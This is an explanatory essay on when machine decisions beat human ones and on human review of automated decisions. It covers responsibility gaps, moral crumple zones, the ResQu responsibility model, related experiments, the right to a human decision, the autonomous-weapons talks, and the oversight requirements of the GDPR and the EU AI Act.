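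*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers four years of decisions in the same county. The tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county investigated. The workers reduced it to 9%. In interviews, they said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for what the tool left out.

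It is less clear whether the workers' decisions were also more accurate. A smaller gap is an improvement only if the extra Black families whom the tool would have investigated were no more dangerous for their children. The county's data can't settle this, because the tool predicts whether the county will later remove a child from home, which is itself a decision by officials. Hospital records provide a more independent measure. *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2022) reports a randomised trial elsewhere in the United States, in which hospital admissions for child injuries fell by roughly 30% when workers could see an algorithm's score. The trial supports giving workers the score, but it didn't test what would happen if decisions were based on the score alone.

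### Conditions for preferring the machine

Machines have mostly outperformed people at narrow predictions that can later be checked against the outcome. These results are weak evidence about open-ended work, such as writing a research report, where someone has to judge the quality. AI models tend to favour their own output, so a model should not judge whether its work or a person's is better.

An organisation has good grounds to prefer the machine's decisions if it can measure an outcome that reflects the decision's purpose, people and the machine have handled the same cases or a random split of them, and someone has checked the effect on each group. The car-loan experiment meets the first two conditions, at least for a lender that cares about profit. Waymo's record meets the first and comes close to the second, since the cars drove on similar streets but not on the same trips. It also covers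 people outside the car, with injury crashes down 93% for pedestrians and 86% for cyclists. The hospital software would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs, but it failed the first condition because cost was the wrong outcome.

In the earlier example of the benefits agency, checking each group separately would change the answer. The software is more accurate than the caseworker overall, but for the 500 of the 10,000 claimants who have irregular earnings, it is wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as she is. A random test of 1,000 claims would include only about 50 from this group, and would find about 10 errors by the software and 5 by the caseworker, a difference that could easily be chance. If the agency tested 400 claims from this group, it could expect about 80 errors by the software and 40 by the caseworker, a difference that chance would hardly ever produce. It could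 then let the software decide the other 9,500 claims, where it is wrong about 1% of the time, and give the shift worker's claim to the caseworker.

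## What human control does to responsibility

Once the agency has divided the claims between its software and its caseworkers, someone has to answer for the mistakes. Suppose the shift worker's claim goes to the software after all, and a caseworker signs the wrongful refusal after looking at it for fifteen seconds. Whether she is responsible depends on what "responsible" means. Causal responsibility is how far the refusal depended on what she did, and felt responsibility is how far she believes it was her doing. Blame is how far others, such as the claimant, her manager and the newspapers, hold her at fault. Legal liability determines who has to pay compensation or face punishment.

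Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, also discuss role responsibility, meaning the duties an organisation assigns to someone. They point out that a person can have a duty to prevent an outcome but almost no influence over it. Requiring a caseworker to sign every refusal gives her role responsibility, but does not in itself give her influence over the decisions. This distinction matters for the value of human review because many organisations want a reviewer who can answer for decisions even if she doesn't make them more accurate.

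### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave no one responsible for the harm they do. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. A system that learns from data may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. If people are responsible only for what they can predict and control, nobody is responsible for some of the resulting harm.

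The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined a weapon that decides to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose the wrong targets, and the more autonomous it is, the less they can foresee its choices. The officer who sent it did not choose this target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

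Adding a person seems to close the gap, because a caseworker who approves every refusal could have stopped any of them. Chiodo and colleagues accept that a final human approval can make it easier to link an outcome to a person, and the tracing condition for meaningful human control has a similar purpose. Sceptics reply that the caseworker may not meet Matthias's requirements either. She can't foresee that the software will treat one busy month as typical if nobody has told her, and she controls very little in fifteen seconds. She can then be blamed for a refusal without being responsible for it.

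Another response is that people can be answerable for an action they neither foresaw nor controlled. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, consider the leader of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't approve each message without losing the benefit of the agent. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, they argue, she still has to answer for it, because she could have told the agent what was confidential and when to ask her, inspected its earlier work and corrected its instructions. They call this strict moral answerability, and it applies even if she was not at fault.

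On this account, the organisation that deploys a system also has a duty to appoint a competent overseer, and the supplier has a duty to provide a system that someone can oversee. Baum and colleagues therefore expect an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and think an abundance is easier to deal with. If nobody can oversee a system properly, the organisation should put off using it. Their argument works well for the group leader, who wrote the agent's instructions and can change them. It is much weaker for the caseworker, who chose neither the software nor its rules, though it does apply to the agency that employs her.

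### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the blame falls on a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both cases, she argued, people focused on human mistakes and paid less attention to the automated systems that had confused the operators.

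Chiodo and colleagues give the example of an Uber test car that had a safety driver at the wheel when it killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber had not programmed the car to recognise people crossing the road outside a marked crossing, and the car spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying the pedestrian variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about how long a person takes to react. The driver faced criminal charges and Uber did not, although investigators also criticised the company's safety culture.

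The driver was partly to blame. She had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and someone watching the road might have braked in time. But the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and people are bad at watching a machine when they seldom have to step in. Uber had designed a job that most people would eventually do badly. If the driver takes all the blame, the company has less reason to change the job, and the next driver may fail in the same way.

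Members of the public also tend to blame the person at the controls. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), David Abbink, who studies how people and robots work together, describes simulation studies of automated driving. People held the driver responsible for a crash even when they knew this was unreasonable.

A moral crumple zone can also make human review look cheaper than it is. Suppose an agency loses $1,000 in compensation and bad publicity for each wrongful refusal, but only $400 if it can blame a caseworker. The agency saves $120,000 by having her sign 200 wrongful refusals, even if she corrects none of them. This leaves the caseworker worse off without helping the claimants.

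### Measuring the reviewer's share

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model puts a number on causal responsibility. It asks how uncertain the final decision still is once one knows everything the machine contributed, and attributes the remaining uncertainty to the person. The formula is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the final decision. The Y terms are the information the machine gathered (Y₁ to Yₘ), its analysis (Yₐ) and the action it selected (Yₛ). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is the sum of −p·log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability. A yes-or-no outcome with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If the software only makes a recommendation, Y, the formula shortens to H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

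Suppose the software recommends paying 5,000 claims and refusing 5,000. The caseworker changes one decision in 200, turning 25 refusals into payments and 25 payments into refusals. Half of the claims still end in payment, so H(Z) is 1 bit. But anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her decision with 99.5% accuracy, and the remaining uncertainty is

H(Z | Y) = −0.005·log₂ 0.005 − 0.995·log₂ 0.995 ≈ 0.045 bits

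Her share of the causal responsibility is therefore about 4.5%, even though she has the final say on every claim. If the software is much more accurate than she is, agreeing with it this often may be her best choice.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. The operator's share of responsibility fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, as measured by sensitivity. When it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. It made no difference whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop it. However, the share rose to 40–50% if the operator and the designers disagreed strongly about which errors were worse, because the operator then had more reason to depart from the machine's choice.

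The model measures how independent a person is of the machine, not how useful she is. The table shows what happens if the caseworker changes a different percentage of the decisions, with the changes again split evenly between payments and refusals.

| Decisions the caseworker changes | Her share of causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% |

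A caseworker who decides every claim by tossing a coin changes half of the decisions and gets a score of 100%. A caseworker who reverses every recommendation gets zero, because the recommendation predicts her decision perfectly. The model is useful for spotting reviewers who have almost no influence, but an agency should not try to maximise the score.

The score is also an average over many decisions. For single events, Douer and Meyer describe an older measure, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the person's choice to decide the outcome. The caseworker could have reversed the shift worker's refusal by herself, so N is 0 and she is 100% responsible for it. By the averaged score, she has 4.5% of the responsibility for the agency's decisions. The claimant wants to know about his own letter, but a manager deciding whether to pay for review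 needs the average over all 10,000 claims.

The ResQu calculations for the weapon assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and has separate information. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared real people with this ideal by having 60 students play factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a red or green signal. Without the signal, half of them could get at most about 69% right, and the other half, who had an easier task, could get at most 87%. Each student worked with two signal systems, one about 69% accurate and the other 87%.

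In three of the four combinations, the students' share of responsibility was within 13 percentage points of the model's prediction. The exception was the weaker inspectors with the better system. The model predicted a 12% share for them, but they took 46% because they trusted their own judgement too much. They would have done better by following the signal. Yet they rated their contribution at 2.5 out of 7 with this system and at 4.3 with the less accurate one. They seem to have noticed that they mattered less with the better system, but they still interfered too often.

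### When people feel responsible

Software can also reduce a supervisor's sense of responsibility by narrowing her choices. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Some participants could choose from all six actions, while others could choose from only four, two or one because an AI system had greyed out the rest. The system never ruled out the right action in the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and the participants then rated how responsible they and others were.

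Only the people with a single action to choose from made more accurate decisions than the others. They also felt less responsible for the crash, and less as though they had caused it or understood the situation. Cutting the choices from six to two had no detectable effect on accuracy or felt responsibility. All four groups gave the system's developer about the same responsibility rating, so the one-action group did not shift responsibility to the developer.

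The gain in accuracy came from the software. People who were offered only one action could affect the outcome only by rejecting it, which they did in about 3% of decisions. Because the AI made no mistakes in the nine situations that counted towards accuracy, the experiment can't show how many of its errors a supervisor with more choices would have caught. It does show that an organisation can take away a person's sense of control while keeping her formally in charge.

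Other experiments found that working with AI makes people feel more responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a bank employee who worked with either a colleague or an AI system. The pair had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants, and the story didn't indicate which of them was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility between the two on a 100-point scale.

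Participants assigned the employee about 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the other team member was an AI. In the first experiment, people who imagined themselves as the employee accepted 48 points when paired with an AI and 41 when paired with a colleague. The difference also appeared when participants judged someone else, and for minor filing errors as well as serious ones. One experiment tested whether people assign the human more responsibility because they think an AI has less freedom to act as it chooses. That belief accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points in that experiment.

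The mistakes in these experiments were imaginary, no one's job was at risk, and the researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance. The scale also left out the bank and the software's supplier, to which participants might have assigned much of the responsibility in a real case. The experiments therefore show how people divide responsibility between an employee and an AI, but not whether they would blame the employee instead of the company.

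People may also use AI to get rid of responsibility. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 participants to choose between giving $5 for a mosquito net for one child and $7 for vitamin A for seven children, or to delegate the choice. In the first of two studies, 17% delegated when they could hand the choice to an AI, and 6.75% when they could hand it to another person. In the second, larger study, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

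When the second study used real donations instead of hypothetical ones, delegation to the AI rose from 26% to 30%, while delegation to a person fell from 21% to 16%. People offered the AI rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people persuade themselves that the AI is capable so that they can hand over the decision with a clear conscience. People who delegated felt less responsible than people who decided for themselves, especially if they delegated to an AI. However, people chose whether to delegate, so some may have felt less responsible to begin with.

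The three sets of results are compatible if felt responsibility depends mainly on having a real choice. Nyilasy and colleagues changed the employee's partner but left the employee just as free to choose. People doubted that the AI could have chosen differently, so they assigned more of the responsibility to the human. Faas and colleagues took away the supervisor's choice, and Hüholt and Szech's delegators gave theirs up. A caseworker may therefore feel more responsible working with software than with a colleague, but less responsible as the software leaves her with less to decide. None of the experiments tested this explanation directly.

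Feeling responsible, or being told that one is, may not improve decisions. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 105 licensed doctors to four groups and analysed the results of the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 per group. The doctors diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their diagnoses. Beforehand, three of the groups read different statements about how responsibility was divided between the doctor and the AI's developers. One of these groups, assigned "dynamic" responsibility, also received reminders of accountability when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

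| Responsibility statement | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% |
| Dynamic, with reminders at disagreements | 71.7% |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference to their accuracy. Doctors told that responsibility was shared equally may have been less accurate than those given no statement, but the difference could be due to chance. The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the group given no statement, though the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 21 points. The equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses more often than the others, so the dynamic group's advantage probably came from revising the right ones.

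Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, and no doctor faced any real liability. The reminders may have worked simply by prompting doctors to recheck the cases most likely to contain a mistake. That would also explain why a general statement of full responsibility had no effect. The results are compatible with the other experiments because a doctor can feel more responsible without knowing which diagnosis to check. An agency that wants fewer errors should probably tell its caseworkers what to check before telling them they are accountable.

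### A recommendation as protection from blame

Judges can expect more blame for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime than for keeping a harmless defendant in jail by setting bail he can't pay, because only the first kind of mistake is visible. Albright used a change in Kentucky law to test whether an algorithm's recommendation reduces the blame a judge can expect for the first kind of mistake.

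Before June 2011, court officers in Kentucky could tell judges whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. From that month, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants rated low or moderate, who made up 90% of cases. The algorithm still calculated the ratings in the same way. If recommendations matter only for the information they contain, judges who already knew the ratings should have carried on as before, but they should have become more lenient with these defendants if recommendations also protect judges from blame.

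Across about 131,000 cases, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% relative to the high-risk group, for whom the law made no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the ratings, so some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases close to the boundary between moderate and high risk. Judges also became more lenient in minor cases where the defendant had no risk factors and the rating could have added little to what they already knew.

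Judges could reject a recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk", so the law did not force them to be lenient. But Albright observed only their decisions, and some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature. Protection from blame is still a plausible motive, since judges in New York have said in court that they released people only because the law made them. In Milwaukee, a district attorney's office set low bail for a man who went on to kill, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the low bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

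Such protection may do some good if fear of blame makes judges jail too many people. At the benefits agency, it could lead caseworkers to miss errors. A caseworker who agrees with the software's refusal of the shift worker can say she followed the recommendation, but if she pays him and he turns out not to qualify, the mistake is hers alone. She therefore has a reason to let a doubtful refusal stand, which lowers the detection rate. The agency can reduce this effect by protecting caseworkers who override the software for a sound, recorded reason, even when they turn out to be wrong.

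### Why shared decisions blur responsibility

A better procedure might make it clear who is responsible, but Naumov and Tao (2025) proved in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that the options are limited. They analysed decisions in which the parties act in turn and each knows what the others have done. A party is responsible for an outcome if, at some point before it occurred, that party could have guaranteed a different outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse if at least two parties are responsible for the same outcome.

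When an American bill dies because Congress fails to override the president's veto, both are responsible and each can blame the other, since the president could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto. Naumov and Tao proved that a procedure with two parties can avoid this only if one of them is a "dictator", who can secure any possible outcome whatever the other does.

The reason is easiest to see when the agency can only pay or refuse. A standard result in game theory is that, in a step-by-step process like this, either one party can guarantee payment or the other can guarantee refusal. So if neither party can guarantee both outcomes, there is one outcome that each can guarantee. If that outcome is refusal, then whenever the agency pays, either party could have prevented it, so both are responsible.

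This happens if the agency pays only when the software and the caseworker both approve. After a wrongful payment, the caseworker and the software's supplier can blame each other. The agency can avoid the problem by letting the caseworker overrule the software in either direction. She is then the dictator, and every decision is formally her responsibility. But under this same arrangement, the caseworker in the earlier example had only 4.5% of the causal responsibility. A procedure that assigns responsibility clearly can therefore still create a moral crumple zone.

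Naumov and Tao proved that, with three or more parties, every procedure without diffusion is an "elected dictatorship", in which the parties' choices lead to one of them deciding alone. For example, a supervisor could send each claim either to the software or to a caseworker, whose decision would be final. The theorems do not cover parties who decide at the same time, as in a majority vote by paper ballot, which can avoid both diffusion and a dictator.

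Chiodo and colleagues describe a related problem when a person and a machine make a decision together. If the software asks the caseworker several questions as it works, her answers show which facts went into the decision and make it easier to explain. But each answer also affects what the software does next, which makes it harder to tell whose contribution led to a mistake. If she only approves a finished letter, her part is clear but the software's reasoning stays hidden. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility unavoidable.

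An agency may be able to reduce the problem by keeping each version of its software and a record of every answer. It could then rerun the shift worker's claim with one answer changed and see whether the decision changes. This would often show which answer mattered. It would not help if either of two wrong answers would have caused the refusal on its own, or if the software gave different results each time it ran.

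### Making the organisation answerable

Abbink and his colleagues at TU Delft argue that a person's responsibility should be proportional to her ability and authority to control the system. By this standard, the agency bears most of the responsibility for refusing the shift worker's claim. It chose the software, decided how much time caseworkers have, and can change both. If the agency has to compensate every claimant it wrongly refuses, no matter who made the mistake, it also has a financial reason to count claimants' losses when it decides whether review is worth the cost.

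The claimant should not have to prove whether the software or the caseworker was at fault. Chiodo and colleagues cite British cases in which workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. No one could establish which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure, and Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could draw on this when people and machines have made a decision together. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma later that year so that victims could claim the full amount from any one of the employers. A similar rule would suit the shift worker better, because he could claim everything from the agency, which could then recover a share from the supplier.

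Making the agency liable does not excuse everyone else. The supplier should answer for defects it hid or should have found, and the caseworker should answer for not opening the payslips if she had time to read them and the authority to act on them. To establish who was responsible, the agency needs to record who approved the rule for averaging earnings, who accepted the software's error rate and who decided how long caseworkers should spend on each claim. If a proper check takes six minutes and a manager allowed fifteen seconds, the manager should answer for the refusal before the caseworker does.

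## Reasons and laws that require a human regardless of accuracy

Even if the agency compensates everyone it wrongly refuses and its software is more accurate than any caseworker, the shift worker may still want a person to decide his claim. He may find a machine's judgment degrading, want somebody to hear his side, hope for leniency in unusual circumstances, or doubt that software should exercise the state's power over him. These concerns about dignity, contestability, mercy and democratic legitimacy would remain even if the software never made a mistake.

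### Huq's case against a general right

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines whether such concerns justify a legal right. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, first defines the right as one to have a person exercise judgment after the machine has assessed the individual. A right to just some human involvement would add nothing, because people already design every machine, choose its training data and maintain it.

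Huq finds no general basis for a right to a human decision. Accuracy doesn't justify it, because American constitutional law requires a process that keeps errors acceptably low across all cases, and machines often make fewer errors than humans. The value of taking part in one's own case doesn't justify it either. Even in criminal trials, most defendants take part through lawyers, and those who represent themselves must follow rules that leave them little freedom.

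Huq argues that the appeal to dignity assumes people treat others with more respect than machines do. An official in a busy welfare office or criminal court may rank someone in a few minutes, discuss their failings in front of strangers and take a dislike to them. An impersonal machine could be less humiliating. This is a good reason not to force a human hearing on everyone, but it doesn't help a claimant who wants one. An optional right to a human hearing would suit both claimants who want one and those who don't.

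Huq still thinks officials should not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, such as when no good measure of job performance exists, or where a decision requires moral judgment. Elsewhere he proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would also protect privacy, equality and fair procedure. The shift worker could then challenge the rule for averaging his earnings instead of asking for a caseworker. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) supports this approach and suggests that the public may in time demand decisions by AI.

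The exception for moral judgment is a large concession, because welfare offices deal every day with questions that are partly moral, such as whether a mother has a good excuse for missing a deadline. Huq and his opponents may therefore disagree less about the principle than about how many decisions it covers.

### The case for a human judge

Tasioulas (2024) offers one of the strongest defences of human decisions in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. He considers a proposal to replace appeal judges with AI, and tests it against the consistent application of law, the value that AI seems best placed to serve. In his view, the rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. A decision should therefore match the law because the judge applied it, not by coincidence.

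The person affected must therefore be able to understand the explanation, and it must justify the decision under the law, which a statistical pattern can't do. It must also give the actual reason for the decision. If the shift worker's letter cites the income limit, but the software refused him because two records didn't match, he will spend his appeal arguing about the wrong thing. Software that applies fixed rules can avoid this problem more easily than software that learned from past cases.

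Tasioulas adds two values that better explanations would not provide. First, a judge can commit herself to the law and to her decision in a particular case, and answer for it to the person who loses. The designers of a machine can answer for the system in general, but nobody answers for the individual decision in the same way. Second, a trial lets citizens and officials reason with each other under laws that bind them both. Tasioulas compares this with Plato's contrast between a doctor who discusses an illness with his patient and one who prescribes like a tyrant and hurries off.

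The law professor Eugene Volokh argues instead that only the output matters. If an AI judge's opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do, he sees no objection in principle to using it. Tasioulas accepts that better or cheaper decisions may sometimes outweigh the values he describes, and would decide case by case. He also accepts that real judges often fall short of his ideal, but replies that it is at least possible for a human judge to meet it.

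That possibility is little comfort to a claimant whose caseworker spends fifteen seconds on his file. Tasioulas's argument supports having a person hear the claimant and decide, but not having a person sign what the software has written. Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh, and that automation changes the decision itself by favouring facts that are easy to count. But they also say that people often review algorithms badly. If they are right, a person should make the morally difficult decisions from the start.

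### Appeals and mercy

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?* points out that a right to contest decisions can increase the number of errors, even though people use it only when they are unhappy with the outcome. If mainly wealthy parents challenge their children's low grades, and the grades are right, sympathetic officials may raise them wrongly.

The same could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose the software refuses 5,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 400 people who appeal, 50 were wrongly refused. An appeals officer corrects 40 of those 50 refusals but also pays 70 of the 350 people who were rightly refused, so wrong decisions rise by 30. Leaving aside the officer's time, the appeals are still worthwhile if a wrongful refusal does more than 1.75 times as much harm as a wrongful payment. Appeals may also reveal a shared cause of wrongful refusals.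 If most of the 40 corrected refusals involve shift workers, the agency can correct its averaging rule and help the people who never appealed.

A caseworker may depart from a rule out of mercy. Suppose a claimant misses a deadline because he was sitting with his dying daughter. The software correctly applies the rule and rejects the claim, but the caseworker chooses to accept it. Her decision counts as a wrongful override in the review inequality, although many people would think it right. Before an agency measures its reviewers, it therefore has to decide whether "correct" means what the rule requires or what a fair official would do.

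Kahneman and his co-authors treat much of the variation between officials as noise. Tasioulas objects that departing from a rule is not noise if there are good reasons to do so and the official reliably recognises them. This condition is hard to meet because officials may show more mercy to people who are articulate or resemble them. Rules can also allow for some mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat repentance as a ground for leniency. An agency could likewise add bereavement to its rules and leave only unforeseen cases to a caseworker, who would record her reason.

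### Legitimacy and public acceptance

Human review may not address some critics' fear that automated decisions escape democratic control. Caseworkers are usually unelected, and their discretion can be as arbitrary as the software. The more important choices may be made when the software is designed. For example, whether to average earnings over one month or twelve is a matter of public policy, but a supplier's engineer may settle it without public debate, and having a caseworker sign each letter doesn't make that choice more democratic.

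People tend to accept decisions more readily when a human is involved. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany about ways of making EU budget decisions. Respondents regarded an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate. But they rated the process and its results about as highly when the system only informed politicians as when politicians decided without it.

A human does not always have to make the decision. In experiments by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, Americans thought court proceedings were less fair when an AI judge presided. The gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand. The gap seemed to come mainly from a belief that a human judge would be more accurate and thorough, so it may shrink as people learn how well machines perform. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, being allowed to adjust a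 model's estimates made people only slightly more willing to use the model.

Public acceptance of a tool can affect the outcome more than the tool's accuracy. Huq describes how the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes after residents pressured it to. The people who took over found far fewer defective pipes per attempt. A human role that kept the tool in use might have been worth some loss of accuracy. But if people accept a decision because they wrongly believe a person examined it, the human role is misleading.

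### Weapons and the argument over control

The dispute is hardest over weapons because nobody can appeal after a wrongful strike. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) accepts that human control sometimes makes weapons safer but gives three arguments against treating it as a general solution.

She argues that a person can make a system work less well. A ship's defences may have to react faster than its crew can, and hundreds of drones exchanging information may behave in ways an operator can't interpret. If a weapon is safer without human control, safety is not a reason to require it.

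Davidovic also argues that control can be an illusion even when the operator has time to think. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and if the operators keep rejecting correct targets, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept those targets. She imagines operators who hesitate whenever an object resembling a school bus is near a legitimate target. Once the developers remove the misleading image, the operators agree with the machine more often and are more accurate on the test cases, but the developers have designed the system to produce that agreement.

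This is a strong objection to testing an interface only on correct recommendations. If the tests also include wrong ones, developers can reward operators for rejecting those, and the same tuning could improve their judgment. The danger is that a cue that misled operators in tests may be the one they need in battle to notice a real school bus.

Davidovic's last argument is that choosing one target is morally no different from defining a class of targets, if the information is equally good. An operator may attack a man because he is approaching a friendly base in enemy uniform, carrying a rocket launcher. A commander may instead instruct a weapon to attack anyone in a certain area who meets the same description. Davidovic would choose whichever method works better.

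Defenders of human control reply that correctly identifying a target isn't enough to justify killing a person. In a 2013 report to the UN, the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns argued that a human should decide whether to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. On this view, being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity because nobody has considered whether he should die. But a gunner shelling a trench doesn't consider each soldier in it either. Anyone who makes this argument must either condemn much of ordinary warfare or explain why an autonomous weapon is worse.

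The time between the decision and the strike may explain it. A commander who orders shelling knows roughly when and where the shells will land. If she sends a weapon to search an area for several days, a man who fits her description may be wounded or surrendering by the time it finds him, and the laws of war would then protect him. Davidovic assumes equally good information, which excludes such cases. So her argument shows that the number of targets doesn't matter much in itself, but it doesn't show that a commander can decide days in advance.

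Accountability supports the same conclusion, because it is fairer to hold a commander responsible for an attack if she could foresee what the weapon would do. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and for limits on the types of target, the area and the length of use for other autonomous weapons. These limits can preserve some human control even when no one approves each shot, as with the modes of the Aegis system.

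### The weapons talks after November 2026

Governments have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, held its review conference in Geneva in November 2026. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

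The conference instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a stronger draft, from about two o'clock on the final morning, contained the word "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Jurist and the Associated Press describe the same outcome.

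Switzerland, the conference president's home country, called the result a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more cautious and said people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by 2026. Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president repeated to the Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, *No weapon, technology or method of war*, 2026).

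States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia joined neither, so a treaty made this way might not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons.

### What European and British law requires

Civilian law goes further. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

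Under guidance from EU regulators, human review takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision, so a signature alone is not enough. Huq notes that the regulation itself doesn't specify whether a reviewer must reconsider the whole decision or only check that the procedure was sound.

Courts have made it harder for organisations to rely on token human review. In 2023 Uber told an Amsterdam appeal court that staff had reviewed the cases of drivers it barred after its software linked them to fraud. The court found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic. In the SCHUFA case the same year, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An organisation may therefore have to prove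 that a person was really involved, though it doesn't have to prove that the person catches errors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring effective review. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used for benefits, hiring and credit. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

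Remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule that no one may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. If each independently catches half of the false matches, only a quarter get through. But if each also rejects 3% of the correct matches, together they reject almost 6%. Two people looking at the same blurred picture will probably make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

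Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring, credit and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Suppliers must assess and document their oversight measures, but the Act sets no minimum share of errors that human overseers must detect, so a supplier can describe a stop button and a training course without showing how many errors the trained people find.

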